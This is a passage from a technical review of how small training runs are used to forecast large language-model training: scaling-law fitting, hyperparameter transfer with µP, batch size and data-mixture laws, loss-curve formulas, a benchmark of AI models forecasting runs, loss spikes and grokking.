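and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Take α = 0.3 and k = 20. The pair A = 400 and B = 400 gives a sum of 563, and so does the pair A = 500 and B = 154. The two pairs predict exactly the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter the sums are 482 and 531, so the predicted reducible losses differ by 10%. In practice the exponents are not quite equal, which separates the terms in principle, but only weakly.

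Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters. They trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of data, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied much more widely. They fitted four formulas to each set and scored them on the same held-out runs, which used larger models or more data.

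The fixed-ratio fits matched their own runs better than the grid fits matched theirs, with a typical error of 0.17 nats against 0.20, but they did worse on the held-out runs, with an error of 0.237 against the grid's 0.156. The grid fits predicted the held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. That percentage overstates the evidence, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs and mostly repeat the fitting with different random starts. Many of the held-out runs also use ratios outside the fixed set, which favours the grid. On held-out runs close to the fixed-ratio design, the grid fits did better in 72% of comparisons.

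The evidence from larger models is weaker. Kricheli and colleagues also examined ten public collections of training runs and compared subsets of equal size. At their standard threshold, the more varied subsets did better only about half the time, though none of the collections allowed a clean test at a billion parameters or more. Varied ratios also don't guarantee sensible constants. On text from Wikipedia, the fixed-ratio runs implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. But the grid's fit had an irreducible loss of zero, which is implausible for text.

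The argument from the algebra is still sound, and following it takes little extra work. Kricheli and colleagues suggest training at two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, for example ten runs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400. The IsoFLOP grids described earlier already vary this ratio, and the original Chinchilla runs, which ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, easily pass their test.

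### Too few constants or too many

Choosing the formula carries a similar risk. Zhao and Ren ran a backtest on Pythia, a public family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the losses of the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the losses of the other three. They used the loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

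| Formula | Average error on the small models | Average error on the large models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without irreducible loss | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| Power law with irreducible loss | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Five-term formula | 2.1% | 33.4% |

A power law with no irreducible loss keeps falling at the same rate forever. It predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, even though that model is less than nine times the size of the largest one in the fit. Adding a constant for irreducible loss removed most of the error. Adding more terms further improved the fit to the small models but made the forecasts worse than with no constant, because five closely spaced points cannot reliably determine five terms and the extra ones fit noise.

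On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text with the duplicates removed, the first two formulas ranked in the same order, but the error with the constant was 10.2%. Even the best of these forecasts is much less accurate than those for Delphi. LAMBADA tests the prediction of one word per passage, and its loss is probably less regular than an average over a large and varied body of text.

### Several methods on Delphi's larger runs

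Delphi allows a more direct comparison, since several methods can use the same 81 small runs to predict the same seven larger ones. *Meta Models* reports these average errors:

| Method | Average error in nats |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula plus a learned correction | 0.0093 |
| The Delphi team's own forecast | 0.0182 |
| The learned predictor without the Chinchilla formula | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees | 0.128 |
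| Chinchilla formula alone | 0.149 |
| A language model fine-tuned to predict training results | 0.204 |

The learned correction comes from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It takes the completed runs as rows of a table and estimates how far a new run will lie from the fitted formula. The formula captures the general trend, and TabPFN adds the details that the formula misses. The combination did much better than either did alone.

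The most surprising entry is the Chinchilla formula alone. Its error of 0.149 nats is 5% or more of the loss. The Delphi team's error from the same ladder was one eighth as large, so the small runs evidently contained the information needed for a good forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits to Delphi's ladder, among others, diverged widely, so another fit of the same formula might have scored much better or much worse. One poor fit therefore doesn't show that the formula cannot predict Delphi.

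All the entries except the Delphi team's are backtests, and the winning method comes from the people who ran the comparison. Its lead also did not carry over to Marin's later run with 535 billion parameters. When TabPFN was given only the four smaller runs, its average error over 14 checkpoints early in the large run was 0.079 nats, against 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law. TabPFN beat Marin's law, with an error of 0.022 nats, only when it was also given the first 3.8% of the large run, which Marin's law did not use.

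### Making the uncertainty visible

A careful forecaster first builds a ladder of training runs that vary in both model size and the ratio of tokens to parameters. Zhao and Ren add that the size gap between the smallest and largest models matters more than the number of models in between, because adding more runs within a narrow range does little to distinguish between competing curves.

The forecaster next holds out the largest runs in the ladder, fits several formulas to the rest, each from many starting points, and chooses between the formulas by their errors on the held-out runs. These errors are a much better guide than the fit to the remaining runs, as the Pythia results show, but they still understate the error on much larger runs. When *Meta Models* left out one compute budget at a time within Delphi's ladder, the average error was 0.0044 nats. The error was seven times larger on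 a run with 333 times the compute of the ladder's largest.

The forecast should therefore include an interval as well as a single number. Resampling the runs shows how much the constants depend on which runs were used in the fit. The range of predictions from all the curves that fit about equally well shows how much the forecast depends on the choice among them. Mlodozeniec and Frei can calculate that range with a guarantee for a three-constant formula in a couple of minutes, but the five-constant formula still takes too much computation at the precision needed. Neither method accounts for a formula of the wrong shape or a change in the training recipe, so the interval should be treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

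*Meta Models* gives such an interval for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, in a forecast recorded in August 2026 while the run was in progress. The central forecast for the final loss was 2.031, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. All 14 of the later checkpoints available for scoring fell inside their own 90% intervals, but they came from one stretch of one run, so they are closer to a single test than to 14 independent ones. The final interval is so wide that almost any plausible result would fall inside it. Marin's official law had no interval, so nobody can tell whether its average error of 0.058 nats over those checkpoints was larger than its makers should have expected.

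## Choosing learning rates, methods and data from small models

Developers also use small runs to choose the learning rate, training corpus or network design for a large one. They can often identify the best option without forecasting its loss accurately. If forecasts from small runs overstate the loss for two corpora by 2% each, the better corpus still ranks first. But developers may choose the wrong option if the ranking changes with size.

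### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A network's width, n, is the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each layer computes its values from weighted sums of the n values in the layer before. The weights are random before training, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and each sum grows only as √n. To compensate for this growth, networks usually start with weights scaled in proportion to 1/√n.

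Training upsets this balance because the change to each weight depends on the values passing through it, so the changes tend to push the sum in one direction instead of cancelling. Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. Together, the n changes move the sum by about n times the learning rate, so the same learning rate has about 16 times as large an effect at width 4,096 as at width 256.

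Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that multiplies its input by V·U, where U and V are lists of n weights. In the usual set-up, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the data and the error. V·U then changes by

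θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is about n, V·V is about 1, and the last term is small, so the change is about 257θ at width 256 and 8,193θ at width 8,192.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve this. A language model's token embeddings move by the same amount per step at any width, so a learning rate low enough for wide hidden layers leaves the embeddings almost untrained.

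### How µP keeps it nearly fixed

The maximal update parameterization, or µP, gives each group of weights its own initial size and learning rate, so that a training step has about the same effect on every layer at any width. It comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. These are the rules for Adam when the large network is m times as wide as the small one:

| Weights | Initial standard deviation | Learning rate |
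|---|---|---|
| Input, including token embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Divide by √m | Divide by m |
| Output | Divide by m | Divide by m |

The usual set-up divides the output weights' initial standard deviation by only √m and leaves all the learning rates unchanged. µP also changes the scaling of attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

The rules for plain gradient descent differ slightly. In the tiny network, they reduce the initial variance of V to 1/n² and set the learning rates to 1/n for V and n for U. V·U then changes by about 2θ at both widths.

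To use µP, a developer sets up the large network by these rules, finds the best settings on a narrow version of it, and copies them to the large one. If the best base learning rate is 0.001 and the large network is 16 times as wide as the narrow one, the rules divide the rate for its hidden weights by 16, to 0.0000625, and leave the rate for its embeddings at 0.001.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using settings tuned on a model with 40 million. Tuning the small model took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large one. The final loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Other differences may explain part of the gap, because the comparison run mistakenly used a different form of attention and the µP run used higher-precision arithmetic. The copied settings worked well, but nobody tuned the learning rate directly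 on the large model, so the experiment doesn't show how close they were to the best.

A smaller translation experiment compared copying settings from a quarter-width model with tuning the full model directly, using the same tuning compute. The copied settings gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and direct tuning gave 35.00. Copying settings without µP made training diverge.

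This works a little surprisingly well, because the small model has to be big enough to have nearly the same best settings as the large one, yet its loss must be much worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) defines fast transfer as the case where the penalty for using a small model's settings shrinks faster with width than the gap in loss between the models. It reports that this often happens in practice, but the convergence of the loss doesn't guarantee it.

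### Depth and mixture-of-experts models

The original theory covered width. Depth needs another rule because each block of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total, so adding blocks can change that total more. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiplied each block's output by 1/L^α, where L is the number of layers, and compared α = 0.5 with α = 1. Only the α = 1 version, which they call CompleteP, kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. At about 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP used 11.8% less compute than µP for models of the best shape and 34.4% less for models with 179 layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also found that settings transfer across depth with α = 1.

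In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extended CompleteP to these models and varied their width, depth, number of experts and expert size. The best learning rate and initial weight size transferred between models with 51 million and 2 billion total parameters.

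Those tests all trained on a billion tokens and kept the fraction of active experts fixed. That fraction matters because each expert trains on a quarter of the batch if one in four is active, but only a thirty-second if one in 32 is. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best learning rate still rose slightly with width. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is over 250 times as large as the largest one in Jiang's tests, so the evidence for runs of that size is limited.

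### Where the theory doesn't explain the practice

The derivation of µP assumes that updates stay closely aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights stay nearly random relative to those inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured both alignments in language models and found that the assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a given percentage change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so wide and narrow networks need equal percentage changes. µP instead prescribes smaller ones for wide networks.

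Weight decay can correct this. With Adam, the size of each update relative to the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. For a network 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, as it does by default in common software, the relative updates shrink to a quarter. Multiplying λ by 16, an approach known as independent weight decay, keeps them the same size. Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred well only with independent weight decay. They concluded that µP mostly acts as an extra warmup, and they could largely reproduce its benefit with a stronger warmup schedule.

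*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) also found that the smallest model's best learning rate didn't transfer to larger models when they were trained with the default form of weight decay. Transfer also failed at one fixed strength of independent weight decay, so switching to independent weight decay isn't a complete remedy.

µP is therefore a useful rule whose original explanation covers only a small part of the run. That makes it risky to assume that the rule will hold under new conditions. Kosson and colleagues show that its assumptions can fail when the batch is large relative to the network's width, which is common in practice.

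### Batch size and the learning rate

A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the parameters, so the developer can usually take larger steps. The linear scaling rule is to multiply the learning rate by k when the batch becomes k times as large. With plain gradient descent, one large-batch step at learning rate kη moves the parameters about as far as k small-batch steps at η, provided the gradient hardly changes during those steps. The random part of the movement also matches. Over k small steps, it grows by a factor of √k. In the large step, the higher learning rate multiplies it by k and averaging over the larger batch divides it by √k, so it also grows by a factor of √k.

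Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, a batch k times as large reduces that size by a factor of √k, so the useful part of each step grows by √k even if the learning rate stays the same. The square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by another √k, so that one large step matches k small ones. For a 64-fold increase in batch size, like the one in Delphi, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by 64 and the square-root rule by 8.

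Both rules fail once the batch is so large that noise no longer dominates. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with two formulas:

steps = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and examples that could reach a given loss. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum of each. At a tenth of the critical size, it needs 11 times the minimum steps and 1.1 times the minimum examples, and at ten times the critical size these figures are reversed. The critical size usually rises during training, as the gradient weakens relative to the noise. A batch size that wastes data in a short run can therefore suit a long one, so the developer also has to extrapolate the critical size.

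### Choosing the training data

There is no theory like µP for choosing a corpus, so developers train small models on each candidate and compare them. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works by training models of up to a billion parameters on 25 corpora. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one with better benchmark scores at a small size also had better scores at a billion parameters. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right about 80% of the time. For the same compute, none of the eight methods that extrapolated a curve through several sizes was more accurate than ranking the corpora at one size.

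The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy leaves about 60 in the wrong order. The experiment also covered less than a sevenfold increase in parameters. It supports using small tests to discard bad corpora, but gives much less support for using them to choose between two good corpora for a model hundreds of times larger.

Developers also have to decide how much of a scarce kind of text to include. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs, mixing plentiful general text with a limited supply of, for example, German or mathematics. If h is the scarce text's share of the mixture, D the total training tokens and U the number of distinct scarce tokens, the model reads each scarce token r = hD/U times. For a fixed model size, their formula for the loss on the scarce kind of text is

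L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

D_eff is the effective amount of data. τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one, r₁ controls how quickly repeats lose value, and γ is a penalty on the scarce text's share. In a run of 10 billion tokens that is 5% German, with 50 million distinct German tokens, the model trains on each distinct German token 10 times. If r₁ were 10, those 500 million tokens would be worth about 347 million fresh ones.

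The best mixtures repeated the scarce text up to 15 or 20 times, compared with a common limit of about four when the whole corpus repeats. The formula was less reliable at choosing the mixture for a larger model. On the largest German model, which Sedova and colleagues had left out of the fit, the best mixture reached the same loss as the recommended one with a median of 58% fewer training tokens. The figure for mathematics was 24%.

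An accurate loss forecast doesn't guarantee a good choice of mixture. On French, the formula predicted the larger model's loss very well (a weighted R² of 0.93), but most of the mixtures it recommended fell outside the range tested, which the study counts as complete waste. The runs covered only about 100 million to 900 million parameters, so Sedova and colleagues caution that the exponents may not hold for models with several billion.

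Their experiments with quality filters show how a short test can lead developers to choose the wrong option. With the smallest data supply, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a quality score worked best for the first 5 billion training tokens. After that, a broader band from the 90th to the 99th did better because the model was repeating it less. A developer who stopped testing at 4 billion tokens would therefore have chosen the wrong filter for a run of 30 billion. With five times as much data in each band, the broader band pulled ahead at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much it didn't pull ahead within 30 billion.

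### When small models rank methods wrongly

The ranking of training methods and network designs can also change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) calls methods scale-dependent if they help little or even hurt at low compute but help more as compute grows.

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of x^(−0.05) and a new one has 1.05x^(−0.06), where x is compute divided by 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The new method's reducible loss is 5% higher at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but falls faster as compute increases.

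| Compute in FLOPs | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.38× |
| 10²⁰ | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.95× |
| 10²¹ | 0.708 | 0.694 | 1.5× |
| 10²³ | 0.562 | 0.526 | 3.8× |

The curves cross at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A developer who tested both methods only at 10¹⁸ would reject the one that saves almost three quarters of the compute at 10²³. Testing at several sizes would show the gap closing, from 5% at 10¹⁸ to 2.6% at 10¹⁹ and 0.3% at 10²⁰. The crossing point is much harder to predict. If the exponents differed by 0.005 instead of 0.01, it would move to 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs.

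The best-measured real case compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both and fitted reducible loss as a power of compute, with exponents of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOPs, far below the 10¹⁶ where the fit begins. Small tests in the measured range would therefore have picked the Transformer, but badly underestimated its advantage at larger scale.

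Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM from all the improvements they considered. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gave figures from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that the difference in slope may itself change with scale. The finding that the gain grows with compute is therefore more believable than the estimate of its size.

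Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data also looked better in tests on small models than it was. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula that the rule wasted relatively little compute in the range Kaplan had tested. But at 2023 levels of compute, a developer who followed it would have used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

Many other methods don't have this problem. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the scaling exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089. Small tests should rank improvements like these fairly well, although the benefits don't simply multiply. Multiplying the individual gains over the LSTM gives a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

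Poor tuning can also produce a false ranking. Kaplan's group found that a network should be about 100 times as wide as it is deep, and many developers, including Marin with Delphi, have used similar proportions. Dey and colleagues point out that the usual set-up disadvantages deep networks because the best settings change with depth. With CompleteP, networks only about ten times as wide as deep were still close to the best. The LSTM comparison could have a similar problem, since Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's results.

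A fair comparison therefore has to test both methods at several model sizes, with each well tuned at every size. That takes more compute than one small test, and developers with hundreds of ideas can't test them all this way. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Nobody knows how many of the methods that developers dropped after a small test would have won at full size.

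## Predicting the course of a single run

The early results of a training run are evidence about how it will end. Researchers have found one very exact rule about what happens during training, but it holds under conditions that large runs don't meet. Less exact rules for the loss curve are more useful in practice.

### The edge of stability

The exact rule applies to full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. Each step moves the parameters downhill by the slope of the loss times the learning rate η. The sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, given by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

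A single parameter is enough to show why sharpness matters. Take the loss ½Sx², which has its lowest point at x = 0 and the same curvature S everywhere. Its slope at x is Sx, so one step moves the parameter from x to

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

If S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards zero. If S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x jumps across the valley at every step and lands further from the bottom. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and after 50 steps x is 0.5% of its starting size. At a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows 117-fold over the same 50 steps.

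*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can still work after the sharpness reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They trained a small network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed near 200 for the rest of training, and the loss fell over the long run despite jumping around from step to step. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

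The same thing happened in eleven kinds of small network, a small Transformer and several standard image networks. The rule also covers momentum, a common method that carries a fraction β of each step over into the next. The threshold then becomes (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.01. The sharpness levelled off at the value the formula gives.

Training would be very slow if the sharpness had to stay below the threshold throughout. When Cohen and colleagues trained one image network with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness reached 2,228. Training at any learning rate low enough to be stable at that sharpness would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

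The 2021 experiments did not show why the swings don't grow forever. Damian and colleagues worked out the main reason in 2023, and adding a second parameter, y, is enough to show it. Suppose the loss is ½S(y)x², so that the curvature along x depends on y. The slope along y is then ½S′(y)x², so larger swings in x push y harder towards lower curvature. Once S falls below 2/η, the swings die down and the sharpness can rise again.

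*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) used this mechanism to make numerical predictions. It averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path, called the central flow. The equation sets the size of the swings so that their downward push on the sharpness exactly cancels its tendency to rise. It closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of six types of network, but did worse at high learning rates and in networks with kinks in their functions. Calculating the central flow takes so much compute that the tests used only small networks and datasets, so it explains training but doesn't save compute.

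The original derivation of the central flow was informal, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since identified a regime in which the flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots the threshold of 2/η, and reports that the sharpness settles somewhat above this value once several directions have reached the edge of stability.

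Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness keeps rising. The rule also fails when developers train on random batches, as they do for language models. Higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep the sharpness lower, but it doesn't settle at a value that anyone can calculate from the settings. Simon and colleagues list both the edge of stability and scaling laws as simple empirical laws of deep learning, but only scaling laws have so far helped to forecast large runs.

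### Loss curves and the learning-rate schedule

The loss of a language model usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls near the end of a run. Formulas like Chinchilla's describe finished runs, so they don't fit the middle of a run, before that drop. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added a term for it. Their formula for the loss at step s is

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

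The forecaster enters the learning rate at every step and gets the whole predicted loss curve. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen and how long ago. Cutting the learning rate by Δ adds Δ to S₂ immediately, 0.999Δ at the next step, 0.998Δ at the step after that, and so on, so most of the resulting drop in loss comes over the next few thousand steps. L₀, A, C and α are constants fitted to earlier runs of the same model.

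Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters. With a peak learning rate of 0.0002, they got L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.55 and C = 0.411. Those constants give the following losses for four cases, two of which are points in the same long run:

| Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 steps at a constant rate | 12 | 0 | 2.737 |
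| 60,000 steps, with the rate falling to zero over the last 12,000 | 10.8 | 0.183 | 2.669 |
| The same run after 30,000 steps | 6 | 0 | 2.788 |
| 30,000 steps, with the rate falling to zero over the last 6,000 | 5.4 | 0.167 | 2.729 |

Lowering the rate reduces S₁ a little, but the gain from S₂ is much larger. The table also shows that a run is easy to misjudge halfway through. After 30,000 steps, the long run's loss is 0.059 nats higher than that of a finished 30,000-step run, although nothing has gone wrong.

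Tissue and colleagues then predicted the curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules they had not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%, even for a schedule that raised the rate again several times. That is roughly 0.005 nats, compared with a difference of nearly 0.07 nats between the first two schedules in the table. But these runs were only three times as long as those in the fit and used the same size of model, so the extrapolation was much shorter than Delphi's.

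Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, changed how the benefit of each cut builds up. In their formula, a cut at step k lowers the loss by

B(η_(k−1) − η_k)·[1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)]

where x is the sum of the learning rates since the cut, multiplied by η_k^(−γ). The benefit therefore depends on how far training has moved since the cut, and not just on the number of steps. The full formula has seven constants, which they fitted to the complete curves of at most three runs. It applies to schedules that never raise the rate after warmup, and to runs that read fresh text at every step.

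The researchers also had a computer search for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This is a demanding test of the formula, because such a search tends to pick schedules for which the formula wrongly predicts a low loss. The schedule it found held the learning rate constant and then lowered it. On a model with 400 million parameters, it beat both the usual cosine-shaped schedule and a tuned version of a similar hold-then-lower schedule.

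Researchers can partly explain why such formulas work. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) splits the loss into what it would be without random noise from the batches and the excess that this noise adds. A lower learning rate shrinks the excess. This simple model closely matched the loss curves of Transformers trained on images, across different schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

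### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

A forecaster often has only the start of a run and no earlier runs of the same model to fit. Zhao and colleagues tested this case with their 682 runs. They took 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, and the other 232 from files that 184 people had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run and predicted eight later points, from 30% to 100% of its planned length. The forecasters that were language models also got the run's settings, a description and extracts from its code.

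To get one skill score for many runs, Zhao and colleagues divided each forecast's error by the error of a baseline that repeats the last value, took the geometric mean of these ratios and subtracted it from one. If a forecaster's error is 0.25 times the baseline's on one run and 1.5 times the baseline's on another, the geometric mean is 0.61 and the skill is 0.39.

| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Runs from Hugging Face |
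|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN, the best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

LC-PFN, a small neural network trained on artificial learning curves, takes only the curve's numbers as input. On loss curves, the difference between its performance and GPT-5.6 Sol's is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5 did better than both, at 0.71, when it was also given only the curve. Adding the description and code made its loss forecasts worse.

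A skill of 0.66 also looks less impressive when the error is measured in nats. On Marin's pretraining runs, the average error was 0.15 nats for Claude Opus 5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30 to 40 times the error of Tissue's formula. The comparison is a bit unfair to the two AI models, because Tissue and colleagues had complete runs of the same model and knew the schedule. The shape of the schedule was not reported for any of the benchmark's pretraining or fine-tuning runs, so forecasters often had to guess when the final drop would come.

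Reward curves show how well a model's attempts score during reinforcement learning. They are so noisy that repeating the last value is a strong forecast. The extra information helped here, raising Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the baseline, scoring −0.15, because it kept forecasting improvements that didn't come.

Every method had trouble predicting the Hugging Face runs, mainly because their logs were sparse. These logs typically had 7 measurements in each 2% of the run, compared with 59 in the other sets. Even curves fitted with hindsight matched the Hugging Face data less closely than the data from the other sets. Zhao and colleagues reproduced nearly all of this gap by thinning the detailed logs to the same density and adding similar noise.

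Showing language models similar runs improved their forecasts much more than letting them work as agents. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, excluding runs from the same experiment sweep, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Three random runs reduced the error by only about 3%. Running the models as agents, with code tools and literature search, cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed their skill by at most 0.11.

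The forecasts were already good enough to help choose which pretraining runs to continue. In a replay of ten pretraining sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per sweep to continue after the first 20% of training. The gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its sweep averaged at most 1% of the sweep's range. Continuing the runs that were ahead at that point took about 50% to 75% more training compute to do as well. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts gave no advantage over continuing the leading runs.

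Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models, some with a code change that froze part of the network after the part of the run that the forecaster could see. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs. It isn't very hard to guess that freezing part of a network does harm, but GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the harm at 0.098 nats, close to the measured 0.116.

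### Runs that fail

The benchmark's worst results were on predicting failures. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. The failures included collapsed rewards, losses that jumped and never recovered, and numerical overflow. When the log excerpt ended 2% of the planned run length before the failure, the best language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four. With a gap of 10%, they did so about two times in three, compared with one in two for random guessing.

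In a more realistic test, each method was applied at up to four points in a run and could raise one alarm. About one false alarm was allowed for every five healthy runs.

| Method | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump in the loss | 17% |
| Rule based on the size of the gradient | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% |
| Decision trees on curve statistics | 41% |

One other rule caught 51%, but it used a measurement that had also been used to define 38 of the failures. Even the decision trees would be a poor way to stop runs automatically. They saved 20% of the planned compute per failed run and wasted 17% per healthy run, so stopping at every alarm would save compute overall only if about 46% or more of the runs were going to fail.

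Some runs recover from a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, but the developer may have to intervene. Google's developers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, and none while training its smaller versions. After each spike, they restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of text. When they trained on the skipped batches from a different saved copy, the spikes didn't return. The text alone therefore did not cause the spikes, and inspecting it beforehand would not have shown when one was coming.

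Researchers can still use small models to predict some instabilities in larger ones. Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2024 that two instabilities known from large Transformers also appear in small ones at high learning rates. In one, attention scores grow until training breaks down. By extrapolating the largest score from smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would be unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did diverge. Such a forecast can rule out a bad setting before the run starts, but it covers only a known cause and doesn't predict the step at which the instability will begin.

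### Grokking

Sudden changes can also be improvements. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in Transformers with about 400,000 parameters, trained on part of a table of arithmetic results. In one case, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same on the rest of the table. For most of that time, neither accuracy curve showed any sign of the coming improvement.

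Measurements inside the network can show progress before accuracy on new examples improves. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer Transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113. They found that the trained network added numbers using waves of a few frequencies. Copies saved during training showed that this mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Accuracy jumped late in the process, as the network lost what it had memorised. But they could design these measurements only because they had already analysed the finished network, so they found the early sign in hindsight. The model was also tiny, and its task was simple enough to understand completely.

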